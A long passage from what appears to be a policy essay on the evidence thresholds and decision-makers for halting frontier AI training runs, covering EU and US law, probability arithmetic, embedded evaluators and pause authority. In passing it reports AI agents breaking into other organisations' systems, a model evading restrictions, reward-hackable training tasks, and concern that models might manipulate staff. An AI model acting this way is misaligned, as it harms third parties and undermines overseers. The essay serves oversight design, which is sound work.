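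The EU's AI Act, unlike the American proposals, is already law. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give facts and reasons. The Commission can then demand documents under Article 91 and test the model under Article 92, with access to its source code if necessary. If the evaluation produces a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce that risk under Article 93. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where "necessary and appropriate", a clause with no separate standard of evidence.

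This matches the evidence required to the severity of the response well, since suspicion is enough to start asking questions but the strongest concern comes only after testing. It is less useful in an emergency because the articles have no equivalent of a provisional order issued within hours. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could stop a run still in progress.

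The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, requires the least evidence about any particular run. It would ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

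Sanders's bill would also ban systems that show any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that one trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. A developer could not build, possess or fund such a system, even if it had never harmed anyone and the company kept it locked away. Proof of the capability would be enough under the bill, without evidence of how or when it would lead to harm.

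Reason objects that the sponsors themselves say today's models have these traits, so the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The sponsors might accept that description, since they want development to pause. But the bill, like a rule against any unexplained deception, would not help an official decide which run to stop immediately. Astra's rating and the Hugging Face breach would both more than meet the bill's test, and so would the routine work of a model that writes most of its developer's research code.

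### The arguments over Section 8

Supporters' best argument for Section 8 is that it lets officials act before a disaster while requiring them to explain themselves. The Kill Switch Act does not let officials act that early, and the June order involved little explanation. Section 8 would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That should discourage them from stretching other powers to cover such cases, although an official could still claim a different reason, such as the fear of foreign military use that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in June.

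The case against the Act's test is that one political appointee would decide whether the risk exists and then choose the officer who hears the developer's objection. Because "material", "impending" and "adequate" are all undefined, a Secretary who disliked a company would have wide discretion to act against it. Anthropic's June paper offered one answer, which was to let an agency act only on specific violations rather than on its own view of the risk, such as a missing evaluation or one that found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. This would protect developers from a hostile official, but would leave the agency waiting for an evaluator's report while a model was attacking someone.

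The bill's first step is defensible for a few days but much harder to defend for the full 45, because the Secretary could keep a run stopped that long on a preliminary view that no technical expert had checked. Requiring a technical assessment within the first week or so would fix most of this problem without slowing the initial order.

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these bills, and those that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse unless someone reintroduces them. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that the Kill Switch Act had to pass this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the superintelligence ban faced long odds from the start. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill"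 for the new Congress that would deal only with AI that builds better AI. It would need a workable definition of that activity, because the September bill uses "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

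## How certain a decision-maker needs to be

The FRONTIER Act does not specify how probable a catastrophe must be before an official may halt a training run. The people responsible for the stops described so far did not publish a probability either. The table compares the evidence they had. Times run from the first relevant signal, whether or not anyone recognized it as relevant.

| Case | Evidence | What it left unknown | First signal to decision | What stopped | What ended the stop |
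|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Reasoning about a hazard, with no demonstrated harm | Whether altered gut bacteria could spread or cause disease | About 13 months | Two types of experiment | Containment rules |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Ferret experiments and laboratory accidents | The chance of a pandemic | About four months from the first accident | New funding for some virus research | A review procedure, three years later |
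| Hugging Face breach | Agents' messages, a network alert, a server takeover, then more break-ins | How far the agents had gone | Six weeks to a brief stop, eight to a lasting one | Hacking tests, then two weeks of reinforcement learning | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Astra | Test scores and expert judgment | Whether the model was really Critical | A few days | Work below a new security standard | Each job meeting the standard |
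| OpenAI's long-running model | Two evasions of restrictions | How common they were | Not published | Staff use | New tests, training and monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor alignment test results | The cause | Not published | Its release | Nothing, since OpenAI canceled it |
| Anthropic's review | A rival's breach, then its own logs | Whether training was to blame | Two days for the tests | Hacking tests and riskier training tasks | Monitoring, isolation and manual review |
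| Fable 5 order | One report of a jailbreak | How much the jailbreak unlocked | About a day | Access to two released models | New tests, a new safeguard and promises |
| Anthropic's delayed run | No sign of danger, but too little evidence of safety | Whether better safeguards would be enough | No signal | The start of pretraining | Planned for January |

Decision-makers in these cases acted before they had confirmed harm. OpenAI and Anthropic each began stopping their hacking tests a day before confirming that their models had broken into other organizations' systems.

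The speed of a decision had little to do with the strength of the evidence. The government acted against Fable 5 within about a day because of what was probably a minor jailbreak. OpenAI had much better evidence by early July, but it was spread across several teams.

Most of the stops were narrower than a halt to training, and none interrupted a pretraining run under way. Most ended because someone had added safeguards, not because anyone had shown there was no danger. Fable 5 is a partial exception, since new tests suggested the original alarm was false.

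We can't tell from these cases how often an alarm is real. They became public because somebody stopped something or found harm. If a developer dismissed an alarm and nothing went wrong, outsiders probably never heard about it.

### The threshold

Suppose someone has to halt a run or let it continue, with no time to learn more. If the run is harmless, halting it wastes F, the cost of a false alarm. If the run is dangerous, halting it avoids M, the net loss from a missed danger. M is the harm that a halt would prevent, minus the cost of the halt. If p is the probability that the run is dangerous, a halt is worthwhile when

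p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

Doctors have used this formula since 1980 to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

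In an invented example, a false alarm costs $100 million and a missed danger costs $1 billion, so the formula gives a threshold of 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. Before any evidence arrives, the chance that the run is dangerous is 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. Then a monitor raises an alarm that is 20 times as likely in a dangerous run as in a harmless one. The odds rise to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 percent, so the run should halt. If the alarm were only five times as likely in a dangerous run, the probability would be about 5 percent, and the run should continue.

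| Evidence | Probability of danger | If M is $1 billion (threshold 9%) | If M is $10 billion (threshold 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | Continue | Almost exactly at the threshold |
| Five times likelier if dangerous | 5% | Continue | Halt |
| Twenty times likelier if dangerous | 17% | Halt | Halt |

By this reasoning, the familiar legal standards are too strict for most emergencies. "More likely than not" is the right threshold only when a false alarm does as much harm as a missed danger. Even reasonable suspicion, which the surveyed judges put at about 42 percent on average, would be right only if a missed danger did about 1.4 times as much harm as a false alarm.

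### What has to go into the formula

The formula gives a wrong answer if p and M refer to different events. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the harm it does. The same mistake is easy to make with a training run. Suppose a model might have a fault that would lead to $10 billion in damage one time in ten. If p is the chance that the model has the fault, M is about $1 billion. If p is the chance that the damage happens, M is about $10 billion. An official who multiplies the chance of damage by $1 billion has counted the one-in-ten chance twice and underestimated the danger.

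M also depends on how much harm a halt would prevent. If a thief already has the weights and a halt costing $100 million would prevent only $200 million of harm, M falls to $100 million and the threshold rises to 50 percent.

The required certainty also depends on whose losses count. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients give the harm of a treatment more or less weight than its benefit, and a developer may do something similar without admitting it. A developer pays most of the cost of a halt, but other people would suffer much of the harm from a missed danger. If the company counts only $200 million of the harm as its own loss, its M is also $100 million and its threshold is 50 percent, so it will continue at 17 percent when society would want it to stop. An official might halt a run too readily, because a disaster would bring more blame than a delayed model.

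The probabilities are harder to estimate than the losses. In the example with a 9 percent threshold, the stronger alarm justifies a halt if the chance of danger before the alarm was 1 percent, but not if it was 0.3 percent. Experts can easily disagree by more than that. In the dispute over altered flu viruses, their estimates differed by a factor of millions.

Developers could partly measure how strongly an alarm indicates danger by recording how often it goes off in runs that later prove harmless. How often it would go off in dangerous runs is harder to measure because few examples are known. Researchers can create examples, as Anthropic did when it trained a model on tasks that allowed cheating, but an artificial fault may be easier to detect than a real one.

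As with insiders' reports, two signals carry their full combined weight only if they are independent. If each is five times as likely in a dangerous run as in a safe one, two independent signals would raise a 1 percent chance of danger to about 20 percent, enough to justify a halt in the $1 billion example. If the second only repeats the first, as it might when two monitors use the same underlying model, the chance rises only to about 5 percent and the run should continue.

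A very large M causes a different problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out the possible errors in deciding whether to sign a proposed treaty against work that would advance superintelligence. Wrongly continuing the work results in human extinction, while a country that wrongly halts it gives up economic, medical and military benefits and may fall behind countries that did not sign. If someone values extinction as a loss of $1,000 trillion, a halt costing $100 million is worthwhile once the probability of extinction reaches one in ten million. Nobody can estimate a probability that small for a training run, and almost any run would exceed it, so the formula could not help an official choose which run to stop.

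### False alarms from repeated tests

If a developer runs one test at each of 20 checkpoints and each test has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. With five such tests at every checkpoint, it is about 87 percent. These figures assume that false alarms are independent.

A decision-maker who hears that a checkpoint failed a safety test, but not how many tests were run, could easily overestimate the danger. Suppose a dangerous run would fail each test 40 percent of the time and a harmless run 2 percent of the time. A failure on any one test is then 20 times as likely if the run is dangerous. Over 20 tests, however, a dangerous run would almost certainly fail at least once, and a harmless run would do so about a third of the time. Learning only that there was at least one failure in 20 tests therefore raises a 1 percent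 chance that the run is dangerous to about 3 percent. But if the failure came at the latest checkpoint, it may be the first sign of an ability the model has just acquired, in which case the 19 earlier passes are not very reassuring.

A developer could make each test less prone to false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the whole run near 2 percent would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent on each of the 20 tests, but a test that rarely gives false alarms will usually miss more real dangers. Following an alarm with a second, different test is often better. If that test also has a 2 percent false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first test's, the chance of it confirming a false alarm at any point in the run is under 1 percent. But a second test with the same leaked answers would repeat the error.

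OpenAI's new monitoring works in stages. Detectors that use little compute examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated checks. People have to respond only to cases that still look suspicious after those checks.

Some developers deliberately accept more false alarms. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. A user whose request is blocked loses little and still gets an answer from an older model. Stopping a training run on equally weak evidence would be much more disruptive.

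Frequent alarms can also lead reviewers to dismiss real problems. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about training tasks as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A developer that counts only its false alarms would not notice warnings that were wrongly dismissed.

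### Why a short hold can need less proof

The threshold formula assumes that nobody can learn more before deciding. A short hold gives engineers time to investigate and costs less than a long halt if the alarm is false.

Suppose a two-day hold costs $2 million, while a long halt still costs $100 million and a missed danger $1 billion. During the hold, engineers run a check that catches 80 percent of dangerous runs but wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, which then go into a long halt. The hold and check cost $7 million on average if the run is harmless and save about $800 million if it is dangerous. A hold is therefore justified when the probability of danger exceeds 7/807, or about 0.9 percent. Going straight to a long halt is better only above about 32 percent, when the expected loss from dangers the check misses exceeds the expected savings from not halting harmless runs.

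Both earlier alarms, which put the probability of danger at 5 percent and 17 percent, now justify a hold. If the check finds a fault, the 5 percent probability rises to about 45 percent, which justifies a long halt. If it finds nothing, the 17 percent probability falls to about 4 percent, and the run can continue.

Medicine has the same two thresholds. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a lower one, below which a doctor neither tests nor treats, and a higher one, above which the doctor treats without further tests. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese framework for AI risk that also has two levels. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs extra protection and oversight, while one that crosses a "red line" can face restrictions on further development.

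A low threshold for pausing a run makes sense when resuming is easy. At Toyota's factories, any worker on the production line may pull a cord to stop the line while people deal with a problem, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites this as a model for AI training. An employee could use this power to sabotage the project, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that requiring senior approval for longer pauses should reduce that risk. Similarly, OpenAI's monitor for long-running models can pause a session, and the user can resume it if the alarm proves false.

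The case for short holds weakens if they keep recurring. Twenty holds of two days each would stop a run for 40 days, and the lost time could do as much damage as one long halt. Officials could also use a series of holds to get a long halt without the evidence for one. Each new hold should require new facts, as the FRONTIER Act does for a second provisional order.

A hold also needs a question that engineers can answer while the run is stopped. A stopped run can't show whether deception will become more common later in training, because it won't produce later checkpoints. Engineers may be able to train a smaller model instead, or continue the run with the model's tools disconnected. While OpenAI held its largest run, it studied behavior and tested safeguards in smaller ones. Such tests work only if the small run resembles the large one, and they would not reveal an ability that appears only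 at full scale. If only continuing the run would answer the question, an official has to decide on the existing evidence.

Whoever orders a hold should also specify what result would end it. Magic, which develops AI for programming, promised that in the worst case it would pause until it had mitigated or contained a dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticized the company for not explaining what would count as enough mitigation. Magic made another, more precise promise that if its models passed certain benchmark scores before it had built adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it would halt development until the tests were ready.

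*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that has to keep risk below a fixed ceiling and finish any pause before it loses its lead. In the model, safety research can add more protection during a longer pause. Among the simple pauses the paper considers, the best length is either zero or the developer's whole lead, and no intermediate length is strictly better. This is a reason to doubt that "a few more weeks" is the right compromise when the aim is to build better safeguards. The result does not count against a two-day hold to check an alarm, such as one to find out what an agent connected to.

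### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

People who accept this arithmetic may still disagree about whether to apply it to a catastrophe. One alternative is the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental policy. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992, says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This allows officials to act early but does not tell them when they must. A stronger version, in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Under that version, a developer that could not show its training run was safe would have to stop.

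Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the stronger version of the precautionary principle is paralyzing because it forbids every option. Halting a run also carries risks, such as delaying a cure for a disease or letting a less careful rival take the lead. If a developer had to prove that continuing was safe, it could fairly ask the government to prove the same about stopping, and neither could do it.

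The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends a narrower rule, that people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad only when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and can avoid the unacceptable outcomes by choosing differently. A two-day hold comes close to meeting these conditions. A year-long halt by one company probably does not, because the company would give up a great deal and might leave the most dangerous work to a rival.

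A fixed limit on risk is another way to make precaution more definite. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that designers of US nuclear reactors must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, and proposes that the board of a government AI project set its own limits. But a limit may be impossible to meet in the time available. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a worked example in which a pause begun immediately would still have to last 35.5 months to keep the risk low enough, but the developer's lead was only 12 months.

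Supporters of cost-benefit analysis would rather estimate the losses on both sides, however roughly. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied this approach to disasters as severe as human extinction. He also suggested working backward from a government's spending on a danger to the probability that the spending implies. The same method works for a refusal to halt. A company that will not accept a $100 million halt to avoid a possible $1 billion loss is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 10 percent, since a 10 percent chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $100 million. An official can ask the company why it believes the chance is that low, which may be more productive than asking whether the run is "safe".

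The strongest objection concerns disasters with no clear upper limit. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that extreme outcomes can dominate the calculation when data about them are scarce and their probability is not low enough to offset their severity. The answer then depends mostly on how bad one assumes the worst case could be. For AI, someone who caps the loss at $10 billion and someone who includes extinction could agree about every log and test result but reach opposite decisions about a long halt.

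The two approaches conflict much less over short holds. If a hold costs $2 million and lets engineers check a specific alarm, about a 1 percent chance of the loss justifies it, even when that loss is capped at $1 billion. The two sides can therefore agree on the hold without first agreeing on the value of avoiding extinction.

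## Who has to be convinced, and what to do when experts disagree

People who agree on a threshold for halting a run can still disagree about whether the evidence meets it, so the rule must also specify whose judgment counts. The people who might decide differ in how fast they can act, what they know, and what they stand to lose.

| Who decides | How fast | What they can see and understand | Interest in the answer |
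|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on call | Minutes | Live alerts and logs, but often not what other teams know | May fear disrupting colleagues or annoying a manager |
| Company safety committee | Hours to days | Test results from across the company, and the expertise to interpret them | Members may work for the company or own shares in it |
| Chief executive or board | Hours for a chief executive, often days for a board | Mostly summaries | Loses most from a delay |
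| Outside evaluator | Days to months | Whatever the company shares, and the expertise to interpret it | Wants to keep its access and its reputation |
| Minister (in the US, a cabinet secretary) | About a day in June 2026 | Secondhand reports and some government tests | Fears blame for a disaster, and may have political motives |
| Court | Hours for a temporary order, much longer for a full hearing | What the two sides submit, usually without technical training | Normally none |

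The people who can act fastest often know little about the rest of the company. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue on June 27 apparently did not know what another team had seen in May. A safety committee could have connected the two observations, but only if somebody had reported both to it.

OpenAI has two such committees. Its Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders (OpenAI, 2025). The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company resolves its concerns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had used this power, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition. But delaying a release would come too late if a model attacked someone during training. OpenAI also said that company leaders would brief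 the committee on safety tests, so the committee depends partly on the people it oversees for its information.

A minister can give more weight to public safety than to a company's sales, but may learn of a danger only by chance. Axios reports that Amazon's warning in June went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already close to the Mythos rollout because large banks planned to use the model. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that government should have the authority because "you have to separate the referee from the team players". Helen Toner preferred to give neither side full control and called for a technically capable agency that works closely with the companies. Toner's proposal is more practical, because an independent official without the skill to interpret a log would still depend on someone else's reading of it.

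Courts are the most independent decision-makers, but the company holds most of the evidence on the first day of an emergency, so a judge is better suited to reviewing a halt than to starting one. Anthropic's draft bill would nevertheless require the government to petition a court first.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

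On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, although it made no redactions to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

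An evaluator may be allowed to publish its conclusion but not the reasons for it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing. Those disclosures help readers who already trust METR, but a skeptical official would need to see the unredacted evidence.

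OpenAI named four evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarizes their work, and much of the detail comes from the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, with possible redactions of confidential material |
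| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records | Its own findings, with possible redactions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behavior such as deception | A few models and their written reasoning, past transcripts and safety cases | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal activity | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

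Neither company has announced that any of these evaluators can stop a training run. The evaluators can warn someone who has that power, and Transluce will give its unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

Two of OpenAI's conditions could keep a warning from reaching the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would normally include a model still in training. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If a manager told staff in person to ignore an alert, there might be no record for Apollo to find. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which would give an official a reason to ask about it.

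Sam Altman pledged in September to give evaluators the same level of access as employees. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the program falls far short of the promise. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

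Gyges is right that evaluators who work at a company's invitation cannot force it to stop, but if they see a dangerous run and are free to report it, they can provide the evidence that a minister lacks. A legal duty to report such dangers, like the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral, would fix much of the problem without giving evaluators the power to halt a run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on development decisions.

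### How many reviewers should have to agree

Suppose five reviewers examine a run. Each catches a danger 70 percent of the time and raises a false alarm about a harmless run 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can halt the run, a danger gets through only when all five miss it, which happens 0.24 percent of the time (0.3⁵). But all five will clear a harmless run only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), so the reviewers will halt 41 percent of harmless runs.

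The table also shows the average loss per review from mistaken stops and missed dangers. As in the earlier example, the run has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, a missed danger costs $1 billion, a long halt costs $100 million and a two-day hold costs $2 million. For simplicity, either kind of stop is assumed to prevent the harm.

| Votes needed to stop | Dangers caught | False alarms | Average loss with a long halt | Average loss with a two-day hold |
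|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 41% | $40.6 million | $0.8 million |
| 2 | 97% | 8% | $8.4 million | $0.5 million |
| 3 | 84% | 0.9% | $2.5 million | $1.6 million |
| 4 | 53% | 0.05% | $4.8 million | $4.7 million |
| 5 | 17% | 0.001% | $8.3 million | $8.3 million |

On these numbers, a long halt should need a majority, but a two-day hold should need only two votes. If a missed danger would cost $10 billion, the best rule is to require two votes for a long halt and one for a hold.

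Real reviewers make many of the same mistakes. They may read the same company summary, rely on the same flawed test, or use the same AI model to search the logs. Reviewers who talk before voting may follow the most confident person. They may also know the people they are reviewing. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

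Suppose that half the time all five reviewers rely on one summary and reach the same verdict, right or wrong, and the rest of the time they judge independently. If any one of them can halt the run, they miss about 15 percent of dangers, compared with 0.24 percent if they always judged independently. If halting requires a majority, they catch 77 percent of dangers instead of 84, and their false alarm rate rises from 0.9 percent to about 5.

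A vote to halt is also weaker evidence when the reviewers are partly dependent. If at least three of them voted to halt, the chance that the run was dangerous would rise from 1 percent to only about 13 percent, compared with about 50 percent if they were independent. A sixth reviewer who read the same summary would hardly help. It would be better to give some of the existing reviewers the raw logs and have all of them write down a verdict before they talk.

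### What the experts disagree about

Reviewers may disagree about the facts, about what the facts imply, or about how much risk is acceptable. Different people are entitled to settle each kind of disagreement, and a vote count doesn't show which kind the reviewers have.

METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic about both the facts and their implications in its review of a February risk report. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, that there was very little risk of those models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a factual error that anyone with the survey responses could check. Whoever can examine the records or run the test should settle factual questions like this one, or like whether an agent connected to an outside server, as long as someone independent can repeat the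 work.

METR also thought the survey was weak evidence even when counted correctly, because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed. It said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion from the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The dispute was about how much a survey can show, so another survey answer would not have settled it. Independent experts who have seen all the evidence have the best claim to decide such questions, and they should publish as much of their reasoning as they can.

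The two organizations disagreed again over the next risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report. It is fair to describe 1.97 as either "not yet 2" or "about 2", but the choice could lead an official to opposite decisions, so experts should report the estimate and its uncertainty as well as which side of a threshold it falls on.

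Some factual questions cannot be settled by any available test. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* recorded that some experts considered loss of control over AI implausible, some likely, and others only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to escape human control, and objects to relying on opaque judgment instead.

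A decision-maker who has to combine such opinions can get different answers from equally reasonable methods. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a run is dangerous at 0.5 percent and another at 20 percent. Their simple average is about 10 percent, which exceeds the 9 percent threshold for a long halt in the earlier example. The geometric mean of their odds, another common method, gives about 3.4 percent, which is below that threshold. Both results are well above the 0.9 percent threshold for a two-day hold, so the decision-maker can order the hold without choosing between the methods. During the hold, each expert can name a test result that would change their mind, and engineers can run the tests that fit into two days.

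If both experts put the risk at 2 percent and still disagree about halting, their dispute is probably about how much risk is acceptable. Technical expertise gives them no special claim to settle that, as Alex Capron told the biologists at Asilomar. The people who would suffer the harm have the best claim, and in practice they act through elected representatives. A company may choose to take less risk than the law allows, but it has no right to accept more on other people's behalf. Legislators can't debate the question during an emergency, so they need to set a limit beforehand. Otherwise, whoever has the power to halt the run will decide how much risk is acceptable.

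### Who may start a pause, and who may end it

The people who can act fastest are rarely those best able to weigh the consequences. Hastings-Woodhouse's rule divides the decision between them by letting junior staff start a pause but requiring senior approval to extend it. A junior employee would stop the run through a designated contact, a role senior staff would take in turns. The contact would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

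If the compliance and risk teams read the employee's justification and found the threat credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would hear the safety case for restarting and make the final decision to resume training or extend the pause.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also require a supermajority of the board to let a model past major checkpoints, such as the start of post-training. On a five-member board that needed four votes to proceed, any two members could block the model. In the example above, letting two members stop a run caught 97 percent of dangers and stopped 8 percent of harmless runs.

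The case against letting any one employee stop a run is that a large developer has many employees who might be wrong. If 200 employees could each stop a run, and each had a 0.1 percent chance of doing so mistakenly in a given week, the chance of at least one mistaken stop that week would be about 18 percent. An employee could also stop a run to help a rival or a foreign government while claiming to be worried about safety.

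One person could stop the run only briefly. Even a mistaken one-hour pause every week would take up only about 0.6 percent of the run's time, plus the time needed to restart. A saboteur would need a senior colleague's approval to do much more damage, and would have to leave a written explanation that investigators could check.

Hastings-Woodhouse also describes a more cautious alternative, in which junior staff could only request a pause and the compliance or risk team would quickly review the request. That would be fast enough for many incidents. When OpenAI's agents were breaking into its systems on July 19, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, so even a half-hour review would have been a great improvement. But a review would be too slow if a model could do irreversible harm within minutes. Since nobody can yet rule that out, and an hour's pause costs little, it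 is better to give junior staff the direct power to stop a run.

Staff may also hesitate to use their power to halt a run. Poor communication from junior to senior crew has often contributed to aviation accidents, and airlines responded by training junior crew to speak up. AI developers could run similar drills and promise not to punish honest mistakes. US law offers limited help. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse tasks that they reasonably fear could kill or seriously injure them, but refusing to work on a training run does not stop it.

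An expert who still objects after the board votes to restart needs somewhere to take the objection. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical dissents. Ideally, its members understand the subject and work outside the dissenter's chain of command. The dissenter could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case, and could appeal the result. The panel should also ask what the next checkpoint would show if the dissenter were right, and have engineers test for it before training continues.
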